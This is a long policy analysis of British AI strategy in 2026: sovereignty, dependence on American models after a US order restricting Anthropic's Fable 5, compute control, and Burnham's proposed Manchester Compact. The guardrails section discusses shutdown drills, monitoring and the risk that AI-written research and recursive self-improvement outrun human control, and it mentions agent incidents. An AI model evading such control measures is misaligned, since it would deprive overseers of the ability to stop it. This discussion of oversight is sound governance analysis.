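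Narayan presented the lab to the Joint Committee on Human Rights as a way to build trust, and argued that "static forms of regulation" might not suit a technology that changes this quickly (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). A supervised trial can uncover problems before a product spreads, but it can also expose people to risks that the suspended rule was meant to prevent, so much depends on which rules the lab may relax. If a hospital tried an AI system that prescribed drugs, patients would need to know they were in a trial, be able to see a doctor instead, and have someone to claim against if the system made a mistake.

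## Whether Britain has a national AI strategy

Ministers have published several plans for AI, but they have not ranked their aims in any of them or explained what they would give up when two aims conflict. They argue that the plans together amount to a strategy. Parliamentary committees and the government's own science advisers have asked for something clearer. The case for that became easier to make in June 2026, when the American government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models.

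### What a national strategy would have to contain

A strategy starts with an aim, such as faster growth or protection from attack. Ministers then have to choose between conflicting aims. For example, a hospital might get the best results from an American model but be safer with a weaker one that no foreign government can withdraw. Somebody with authority over several departments has to be responsible for the plan, the Treasury has to fund it, and it needs measures that could show it had failed.

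| Plan | Aim | Choices between aims | Owner | Money | Measures of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy (2021) | Investment, wide benefits and good governance | Few | Office for AI, which no longer exists | Little new money | No overall numerical target |
| Action Plan (2025) | More computing power, more use of AI, stronger British companies | Growth first; little on conflicts with safety | DSIT, until its abolition | £2 billion for computing; up to £500 million for Sovereign AI | Recommendations met; a computing target for 2030 |
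| Industrial strategy (2025) | Growth in eight industries | Which industries to favour | Business department | Spread over many programmes | A top-three world position in technology by 2035 |
| Security measures (2023 onwards) | Protection from dangerous AI | Safety first, according to ministers | Mostly the Cabinet Office | £415 million in the October 2026 package | No overall measure |

Only the 2021 document is titled a national AI strategy. The release of ChatGPT soon made the strategy's ten-year aims outdated, and DSIT absorbed the unit responsible for it in early 2024.

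Ministers judge the Action Plan mainly by how many of its recommendations they have carried out, but Britain could carry out all 50 and still end up more dependent on American companies.

In the industrial strategy, ministers set a goal of making Britain one of the world's top three places to start and expand a technology business by 2035, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*. They also pledged to build sovereign capabilities in AI and other fields, meaning those that Britain controls enough to rely on if a foreign supplier or government withdraws access. But they have refused to list these capabilities, citing national security, so outsiders cannot check whether they have kept the pledge.

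### The case that the plans already form a strategy

On 8 July 2026, twelve days before Burnham took office, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the Business and Trade Committee the fullest defence of the government's approach.

He said a country has to decide how much to focus on inventing the most advanced AI and how much on spreading its use. In his view, the United States concentrates on invention, and India on getting small, practical models to very large numbers of people. He said Britain would put most of its effort into adoption and compete at the frontier only in selected fields. When Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said this sounded like "a bit of both", Narayan denied that it was a hedge, because the government had chosen particular targets for both invention and adoption.

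Narayan also had a theory of sovereignty. A sovereign country, he said, can get the inputs it needs and can shape the technology according to its own values. Britain would achieve this by climbing a "ladder of strategic leverage":

1. Secure enough of what it cannot make. Narayan had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips to come to Britain.
2. Buy from more than one supplier. He had approached Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, American rivals of the chip company Nvidia, as well as British firms.
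3. Build British products in a few areas, such as cyber security, AI for science and the design of chips for running trained models.

This is more than a list of projects, because Narayan had also ruled out a publicly funded rival to the best language models. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, had made a similar argument in April. According to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, she said that sovereignty meant reducing excessive dependence and making Britain indispensable to others, rather than trying to "go it alone".

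The government could also cite the 2021 National AI Strategy as a warning against writing everything down. Ministers can adjust faster when they buy chips and back companies as opportunities arise than when they follow a ten-year plan.

But Narayan gave the committee no budget or measure of success for the ladder as a whole. Two ministers also seemed to describe its top rung differently on the same day. According to Chi Onwurah's account in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026), Kendall told another committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing power while Narayan was ruling out a frontier language model. Kendall may have meant models other than language models, but a company deciding what to build could not have been sure.

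### The case that they are a list of projects

Critics had been complaining about this lack of clarity for months. In November 2025, *Navigating AI Sovereignty*, from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, answered "not yet" to the question of whether the government's approach would let Britain make its own choices about AI.

MPs disagreed about what technology sovereignty means when they debated it in March 2026. The Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley suggested that sovereign technology is something "a foreign power could not switch off" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, said Kendall's definition was based on leadership in particular technologies. She gave the example that if Britain leads the world in protein folding, an American company may be less inclined to switch off its chatbot here during a dispute over Greenland (Parallel Parliament, *Technology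 Sovereignty*, 2026).

These definitions lead to very different budgets. Under Wrigley's definition, Britain needs a replacement for every foreign system it cannot do without, whereas under Kendall's it only needs to make some things that other countries would not want to lose.

Onwurah followed up the debate with a letter. Narayan (2026) replied in April that sovereignty was "complex and multifaceted" and that the government had sought to set out its approach "in various settings". The problem is that the approach is scattered across those settings.

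The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and Cabinet, put it more bluntly in a July letter to Narayan, writing that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" instead of a country able to shape the technology. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) reported the letter when it came out in October.

That month the Treasury announced what it called Britain's "ambitious plan for AI", a Budget package that included a biosecurity laboratory, chip design in Edinburgh and a talent centre in Manchester. Four days later, Woollacott (2026) reported in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* that the trade body UKAI thought the approach too fragmented and wanted a unified plan. UKAI's members might well gain from more spending on British AI, but the government's own advisers had also asked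 for a national plan.

The critics are right that choices are missing, but the phrase "a list of projects" is unfair to Narayan's ladder, which gives ministers a theory of what to buy and what to build. Ministers have not turned that theory into a plan for what departments should do when growth, access and safety conflict.

### What the committees have asked for

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July, followed an inquiry into how science can serve foreign policy. The committee had chosen health, quantum technology and space as its case studies, but the American action against Anthropic the month before gave it a striking example from AI. It asked the government to:

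- define technology sovereignty, particularly for AI
- explain the balance between capability at home, dependence on trusted partners and membership of wider networks of allies
- identify the main dependencies in supply chains and use the results to guide investment and public purchasing
- publish cross-government strategies, with delivery plans, for space and for six frontier technologies, one of which is AI

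The government already has a framework for such decisions, called "own, collaborate, access", under which ministers decide whether Britain should own a technology, develop it with partners or get access to it from abroad. Onwurah told the Commons that this was a useful foundation, but that ministers applied it at too high a level to guide decisions. AI is too broad a category for one answer. Britain might want to own the computers that run its defence systems, share the cost of a scientific model with allies and buy ordinary office software from America.

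The committee also rejected the national security argument for secrecy. It thought Russia and China would learn little from a list of Britain's ambitions, while secrecy was leaving British technology companies "in the dark", as quoted by Pinsent Masons. Ministers could meet both concerns by publishing the capabilities they want and withholding details of specific weaknesses, such as a hospital system with no backup.

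The MPs warned that without an overarching plan, Britain risked "substituting activity for strategy", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. They were writing about science diplomacy as a whole, but the phrase also fits a plan whose progress ministers measure by counting completed recommendations. In an earlier report on digital government, the same committee called reliance on a few large technology suppliers an "unacceptable point of weakness" for public infrastructure, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026).

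In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for a different document, a strategy for fitting existing, proposed and new laws together so that people would trust AI enough to adopt it. Such a strategy could settle who has to report an incident or hand over a model for testing, but not whether Britain should design its own chips. Even if the government gave both committees what they wanted, it would still have to explain how its laws and purchasing fit together.

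The Council for Science and Technology asked for a plan and for someone to be responsible for it. Koopman reports that it wanted ministers to map Britain's AI infrastructure, appoint one official to coordinate investment decisions and decide "where dependence is acceptable". AI strategy and Sovereign AI now belong to different departments, so this official would need authority over both.

### The American order of June 2026

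Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model for general use in early June 2026. Three days later, on 12 June, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel's analysis for the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the order applied to people by nationality, not location. It therefore covered British customers in both London and New York, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended the models for all customers, including Americans, to avoid the difficulties of complying. The American government's reasons were national security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak.

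The immediate damage to British users was probably small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it yet, and the order did not name any older models. Washington partly lifted the restrictions within four weeks, and by late July the AI Security Institute was running Mythos 5 in its own tests. But access problems also extended beyond Anthropic. According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, the science committee reported that OpenAI's latest models had gone only to a small group of American organisations approved by the Trump administration.

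Onwurah called the order a "watershed moment" that showed there was a "kill switch". Britain got no exemption for being an ally, and a British customer's contract with Anthropic was no protection against an American government order. If the NHS had spent two years building a model into its appointment systems, a similar order could stop those systems overnight. Hurel notes that European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at a G7 summit soon after the order without discussing it.

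Foreign customers also have little way of knowing which model might be next. Trump set up the American process for vetting new models ten days before the order, and its threshold is classified. Hurel contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand access to a model and for what purpose.

In July Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain's ability to get models for evaluation was "very tenuous", and gave this as a reason for building British sovereignty.

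### Who controls the computers in Britain

Building more data centres in Britain does not by itself give the country control over their computing capacity. Oxford researchers calculated that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1% of the world total (University of Oxford, *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, 2026).

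Foreign cloud companies operate most of the rest through a "control plane", the software that manages the machines and controls who can use them. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, told parliamentarians that if those companies or their governments restricted access, the servers in British data centres "could become unusable". British law still applies to foreign-owned data centres, so ministers could order the operators to keep them running. But an American company might then face conflicting orders from two governments, and British engineers could struggle to run the machines without its software.

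This weakens the first rung of Narayan's ladder. If American companies own and operate the 100,000 chips he negotiated for, those chips will add to the 4% but not to the 0.1%. He is right that British companies cannot build AI for the NHS without computing power nearby, but they also need to know that nobody abroad can turn it off.

Storing data with American companies raises a similar difficulty, because the US Cloud Act lets American authorities demand it even when it is kept in another country. In March 2026 a minister, Ian Murray, said that DSIT had made no central assessment of what the Act meant for British government data, Computer Weekly reported. Without such an assessment, ministers cannot sensibly decide where dependence is acceptable.

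### Five ways to reduce the dependence

| Option | Known cost | Protection if America cuts off access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a national frontier model | More than £20 billion sought for sovereign infrastructure; no price for the model alone | Strong, if Britain also controls the computers | Could soon fall behind |
| Hold a stake in parts of the supply chain | £1.1 billion for the chip industry | Indirect, through bargaining power | Others may not need what Britain makes |
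| Build a model with allies | Not known | Strong, if each partner holds a copy | Slow to agree |
| Use open-weight models | Free or cheap to obtain; computers and staff cost extra | Strong for models already downloaded | Behind the frontier, and often Chinese |
| Secure access by treaty | Little direct spending | Depends on the other government keeping its word | May require concessions elsewhere |

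British technology bosses asked Burnham for the £20 billion in September, according to *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026). That is more than 35 times the roughly £560 million that the Sovereign AI Fund has after the October Budget. In June a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, RUSI reported. Thales UK belongs to a French group, so whether the model would be fully sovereign depends partly on how one defines sovereignty. The Alan Turing Institute has proposed an open-source British model, which the Council for Science and Technology asked ministers to consider.

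A modest national model could be worth having for defence or health records, where control may matter more than the latest abilities. Matching the best American models would be much harder to justify, because Britain would have to pay again for each new generation.

Narayan's ladder relies more on the supply chain. In July 2025 the Council for Science and Technology's *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025) made six recommendations on skills, finance and access to infrastructure. Starmer announced a sovereign computing strategy in June 2026 alongside the £1.1 billion for chips, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026).

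This approach works if Britain makes something that others cannot quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Britain has no equivalent in AI, and even its strength in protein folding owes much to the American-owned Google DeepMind. Bargaining power can also only discourage the US government from cutting Britain off. A British chip design business would not keep a hospital's software running if that happened anyway.

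The Oxford researchers would rather Britain joined Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in developing advanced AI, because no middle power is likely to reach the frontier alone. Their models are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus, the European aircraft maker. The partners would have to agree where to put the computers, how to split the cost and whether armed forces could use the AI. If each partner held a full copy of the weights, none could cut off the others. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) also recommends combining national strengths with alliances.

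Open-weight models are the quickest protection, since nobody can recall a model that a hospital has already downloaded. The leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, although the gap may be wider in other skills. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards open-weight models, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A hospital would still need computers it could rely on and staff to check the model for hidden faults, and it would depend on a foreign developer for new versions.

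A treaty could guarantee notice before any cut-off, or exempt hospitals and the Institute from one, but Britain would have to make concessions to get it. Onwurah said that Britain's pharmaceutical agreement with the United States had secured exemptions from tariffs but also appeared to involve significant commitments on domestic policy. In return for guaranteed access to AI, Washington might ask Britain not to regulate American developers. Trade agreements also commonly let a government set aside its promises for national security, the reason Washington gave in June. Hurel makes a less ambitious proposal for shared, published standards on who gets access to frontier models. These would make a sudden exclusion easier to challenge, though they would not stop a determined president.

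Britain would need computers under its own control to run any model itself. The Oxford researchers' other recommendation, sovereign control over the computing that critical national functions need, is therefore a sensible place to start. Public services could keep buying the best American systems and, with a tested open-weight model installed on those computers as a fallback, lose much less if access stopped. The cost would depend on how many services count as critical, which ministers could work out from the map of AI infrastructure their advisers have asked for.

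### How ministers have ranked growth, security and safety

In July 2024 Labour pursued growth and safety together. Within a fortnight of the election it had promised legislation on frontier models and was commissioning the plan to expand the use of AI.

By January 2025, the government was putting growth ahead of regulation. Launching the AI Opportunities Action Plan that month, Keir Starmer said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. In February, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, making security part of the growth policy. The promised frontier AI bill, meanwhile, was delayed.

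Ministers put more emphasis on national power in 2026. In the government's January report on the Action Plan, Starmer still promised growth "while upholding the highest standards of safety", but Kendall described AI as a driver of "economic strength and hard power". Her speech on sovereignty followed in April. In July Narayan told MPs that AI posed "the single most important set of risks for our country", though he also said the government had put most of its effort into adoption.

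After that summer's incidents with AI agents, ministers explicitly put safety first. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that the "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people. In his October speech at Imperial College London, Narayan called public safety "a non-negotiable priority". Later that month, HM Treasury repeated Kyle's argument that Britain would realise the economic opportunities only if its infrastructure, services and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats. It gave £415 million to four security projects and added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund. At the end of November, Burnham made human control of AI his "core principle", according to the Prime Minister's Office.

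A ranking of aims matters most when they conflict. Six days after Burnham's statement, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, put access to frontier models ahead of compulsory testing. His reasons were partly about safety, so he did not openly contradict Narayan. But if safety is the overriding priority, ministers need to show that losing access to a model would be more dangerous than letting its developer release it untested.

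## Britain's international role and the proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree on how to keep advanced AI under human control. Andy Burnham calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact, after the city where he will host the group's leaders on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). In early December 2026, the compact consisted of four principles with no legal force.

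### What Britain brings to the talks

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so Britain's influence comes mostly from its expertise and from bringing other governments together.

After the Bletchley summit, Sunak's government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it could cause harm. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the AI Security Institute supports it. Cavanaugh and Singer write that it involves over 100 experts and has an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 governments. The experts do not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same facts.

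Britain also chairs the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the minister Lord Wood of Anfield told the Lords in September 2026. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include the United States, France and the European Union, but not China. Researchers from several countries run the same tests on a model and compare results to see whether a finding depends on who did the testing.

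The Institute's early test of Mythos Preview in April 2026 raised Britain's standing further. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the Institute, and she planned to work with France, Germany and Canada. But companies can withdraw such early access. By September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, was asking Burnham in the Commons about Anthropic's decision to withhold its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

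Cavanaugh and Singer think British industry could provide leverage too. They suggest Britain could offer the United States and China its strengths in scientific AI and infrastructure in return for their models. This might help Britain obtain AI, but it seems unlikely to persuade either government to accept rules for its own companies.

### The refusal in Paris

In February 2025 France, China, India and dozens of other countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but Britain and the United States did not.

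The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but objected that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Downing Street denied following Washington, and Britain did sign separate statements in Paris on sustainability and cyber security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, instead warned against paralysing AI with regulation, as Stan recalled in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

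The declaration was not binding and ministers mostly agreed with it, so Britain had little to lose by signing except American goodwill, which Keir Starmer badly wanted just before his first visit to Trump's White House. The two governments could still have reached the same decision for different reasons.

If the Paris text was too vague for his predecessor to sign, Burnham has to make the Compact much more specific to meet the same standard.

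### Agreements with Washington and the companies

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024, before Labour took office, to work together on AI testing (IT Pro, *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*). They jointly tested Anthropic and OpenAI models later that year.

The Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed during Trump's state visit in September 2025, was much broader, covering AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. It included cooperation between the Institute and its American counterpart on good practice in testing models. The deal was not legally binding, and its progress depended on wider trade talks. In December 2025 the American government suspended it, reportedly out of frustration over British food standards and Britain's tax on large technology companies.

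Since then, British access has depended on individual decisions in Washington. The 2025 deal did not prevent the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models or the block on British testers, which the White House reportedly reversed in October.

Ministers have also signed memoranda of understanding with the companies, which record intentions without creating legal duties:

| Company | Date | Main subject |
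|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Using its models in public services |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Possible investment in data centres, use in public services, and sharing technical information with the Institute |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Priority access to scientific tools for British researchers, and safety research with the Institute |

Anthropic's memorandum did not stop it from withholding Mythos 5.1 nineteen months later.

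These arrangements also make it harder for Britain to look neutral, because the government hopes for investment from the companies it wants the world to regulate. Some former British leaders also work for these companies. Sunak is a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, called him the "driving force" behind the Bletchley summit. George Osborne, a former Conservative chancellor, runs OpenAI's work with national governments.

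### Burnham's plan

Burnham first set out his ambition at the United Nations in September 2026, when he said Britain could be an "honest broker" and draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He argued that Britain was well placed to do this because it was America's closest ally and had deep ties to the EU and working relationships with China, India and Brazil. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

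Britain had not signed that month's Finnish-led declaration on human control of AI, yet two months later Burnham made human control his core principle. The declaration called for mandatory measures, which may be why he preferred to start a new initiative rather than join it.

Burnham was more worried by the time he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee on 30 November. He had received the Institute's letter about AI building AI the day before. The Prime Minister's Office said he had also spoken that weekend to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days.

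Burnham told MPs that Britain did not have "a monopoly on the wisdom" and was offering its principles to start a conversation, according to the transcript Byrne published. He would take them to the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump was due to hand the presidency to Britain. Burnham would then have nearly a year to turn them into an agreement.

### What the four guardrails would require

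Downing Street calls the principles "guardrails". It has described what they should achieve, but not who would have to do what. The table gives one plausible set of duties that could follow.

| Guardrail | A company might have to | A government might have to | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Monitor its AI systems and be able to stop them | Do the same with its own AI | Unannounced shutdown drills |
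| Transparency | Disclose known risks and report incidents quickly | Receive reports and warn other countries | Compare reports with logs and staff accounts |
| Independent checks | Open its models and records to outside experts | Appoint or approve the experts | Have the experts publish any refusal of access |
| Beneficial use | Screen customers and block dangerous requests | Define who counts as a bad actor | Try to get past the screening and safeguards |

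The control guardrail begins with AI doing "what we want", but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. A company could more honestly promise to notice when a system goes wrong and stop it. Inspectors could test this by ordering the company to halt a group of agents and timing how long it takes.

It would be harder to judge whether people control a company's research when AI does most of it. A manager might approve every training run but no longer understand the AI-written code behind it, and the company could still say that a human had made each decision. Unless governments specify how much that person must understand, a company could comply and still carry on with the recursive self-improvement that worries Burnham. Governments would also have to decide whether the rule covers their armed forces, which Downing Street's announcement does not mention.

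Transparency is hard to enforce because outsiders may never hear about an incident that a company keeps quiet. Whistleblowers and victims would reveal some incidents, and governments would then need to warn one another. But if the reported limit on information sharing in Britain's October cyber package applied to AI incidents, Britain could not pass reports to 12 of the other 18 countries in the G20, including Japan, India and China.

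Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside AI laboratories. Washington might allow American experts into OpenAI, but it would be very unlikely to admit Chinese ones, and Beijing would presumably be as reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to DeepSeek. It would be more realistic for each country to inspect its own companies using agreed methods. Other countries would have to take some of the results on trust, though they could repeat some tests once a model was on sale.

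The beneficial use guardrail is the vaguest. No inspector can verify that AI in general is "a force for good", though keeping dangerous models away from criminals is a more definite task. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", which is hard to reconcile with publishing open weights, as many Chinese developers do.

The Compact could also be used against Britain. If it let each government decide for itself who was a bad actor, American officials could cite it to support another order like the one that cut off Fable 5's foreign users.

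### Whether anything would be binding

The G20 cannot compel its members, as Stan points out, although governments later cite the wording it agrees. A leaders' declaration in Manchester would therefore carry political weight but create no legal duties. A treaty could create such duties, but only for countries that ratified it. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024 but has still not ratified it.

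There are options between the two. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* gives two examples from finance, the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel III rules. The G7 set up the task force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its members review one another's laws and publish lists of countries that fall short, which makes banks warier of doing business there. The Basel III rules, which followed the 2008 banking crisis, bind a bank only once its own country has put them into effect.

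The Compact could borrow from both models. Governments could agree on standards for AI developers, review one another's enforcement and name those that did too little. But either model depends on national law, so Britain will probably need an Act to carry out the Compact, even if it waits for the Compact before legislating.

### The Institute's standards and its offer of help

Before the Miami summit, the Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham announced this on 30 November, which gave the Institute a few weeks at most.

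Useful standards would settle practical questions, such as how long testers need with a model, whether its safeguards should be on and how many attempts to run. Without them, two institutes could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. The Institute had something to build on, because Kendall had promised in April that Britain would use the network's July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models.

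The US government may find this part of the plan the easiest to accept. At a meeting it hosted in September, G20 ministers had already encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI".

Burnham also offered the Institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations. A country without its own institute could send researchers to London for training, or ask for help testing a model its hospitals use. Governments that received such help would have a reason to support British standards.

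The Institute could not help everyone, though, because its technical staff is small and its own testing already has to fit around companies' release dates. Companies also share unreleased models with it in confidence, and might share less if they thought its findings would reach many other governments.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December, four days after Burnham's evidence, King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch a separate set of AI principles. The principles are named after Dumfries House in Scotland, where he had brought AI leaders together in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises private discussions on international affairs, ran confidential talks between the two events.

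Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that helped to write the Dumfries House Principles on AI, according to Constantin's *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The principles say that AI should serve people and the environment, developers should be prudent with frontier AI, and society should share the benefits and burdens fairly, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that people should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

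These ideas overlap with Burnham's guardrails on control and beneficial use. The foundation's announcement does not mention incident reports or outside inspectors, either of which would require more of the companies. It says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system, and it describes the companies as contributors, not signatories.

Speaking for OpenAI, Osborne welcomed the principles and said developers had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Taken literally, this would mean delaying a model whenever safety work fell behind, but the principles give nobody the power to make OpenAI do so. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, came closer to describing a rule when he called for clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and for the means to intervene when something goes wrong.

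The King has to stay out of party politics, so he could hardly have launched a proposal for a law that ministers had not agreed to. His advantage is that competing companies accept his invitations. Burnham mentioned the King's work to MPs alongside his own plan. The companies' involvement in the King's work should at least make it awkward for them to oppose human control in Manchester.

### How other governments and the companies see it

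In September, before Burnham announced his plan, the US government asked the G20 not to create new institutions for governing AI, Stan reported. All the members, which include Britain, then endorsed the US government's Carolina Principles, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

The Star describes the principles as a call to avoid new regulatory bodies, but the ministers' published statement is milder. Ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over technology policy and to focus new rules on problems that existing ones cannot address. Burnham could reasonably argue that AI improving itself is such a problem, but the statement does not mention loss of control over AI, though ministers agreed it only weeks after the summer's incidents with AI agents.

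The American position could still change. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported divisions within the administration, and Trump had already set up a process for vetting new models in June. Burnham told MPs that he was borrowing the word "guardrails" from Trump, presumably to make the idea more acceptable in Washington.

China also endorsed the Carolina Principles. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* argues that this was tactical, because both superpowers benefit from weak outside limits while they compete over open-weight models. If so, Beijing may sign a general statement about human control, as it did at Bletchley, but resist anything that restricts its developers. Burnham would also have to overcome the growing split described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

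The EU would have to change least, because the Compact would bring other countries closer to the EU's AI Act. TechRepublic reported that European delegates still had concerns about the Carolina Principles after the meeting. They are likely to worry about a weak Compact too, because companies could use it to argue for relaxing the Act.

AI companies have supported common standards in general terms and, according to Brookings, have made their own proposal. Brookings wants governments to accept it but add enforcement, including audits of companies' behaviour. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept his four principles, Burnham pointed to calls from within the industry for intervention, which are not promises to accept specific duties.

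If the whole G20 will not agree, Britain could go ahead with a smaller group. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. A coalition without the United States and China would include few frontier developers. Its members could still set common conditions for selling AI in their markets, and a company would find it much harder to give up customers in Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU together than in Britain alone.

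### Whether agreement abroad has to come first

Before Burnham took office, Labour ministers linked British law to international policy but did not say that one had to wait for the other. The minister Twycross (2025) wrote in July that the government was clear in its "ambition to bring forward AI legislation", and that the legislation had to fit within a broader global approach to AI security. Business Quarter reported that by December 2026 the government wanted international agreement before a dedicated law.

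Waiting makes most sense for rules that affect when companies can release a model. If Britain required four weeks of tests and Japan required six weeks of different ones, developers would have to repeat work and might launch late in both countries. A common test would avoid this. It would also reduce the danger Reynolds described on 6 December, since companies would have less reason to delay a launch only in Britain.

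Some supporters of very strict rules also want to start with international action. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that Britain is uniquely placed to lead talks on an international ban on developing superintelligence. A British ban alone would leave developers free to do the same work in California.

Ritchie takes the opposing view that a domestic law would give Britain more to bargain with, and this argument is strongest on incident reporting. Burnham wants other governments to make developers report incidents quickly, but Britain does not yet require this of Google DeepMind in London. British negotiators would be more convincing if they could show other countries a working definition of an incident and what Britain had learned from the first reports.

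The history of ozone regulation partly supports Ritchie. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. It later pushed for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, partly because American companies wanted their foreign competitors to face similar limits. But the United States was one of the largest producers of CFCs. Britain has far fewer frontier AI developers, so a British law would put less pressure on other countries, though they could still learn from it.

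Delay also carries a risk. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months. At that pace, the tasks would become more than five times as long in the year between Burnham's announcement and the Manchester summit.

Britain could introduce some guardrails before an international agreement and others after it. Ministers could require incident reports now, with little risk to access, and leave the timing of pre-release tests to the international talks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants both domestic safeguards and an international convention. A draft bill early in 2027 would let Parliament start work on the rest, and would give the governments coming to Manchester a specific text to accept, amend or reject.
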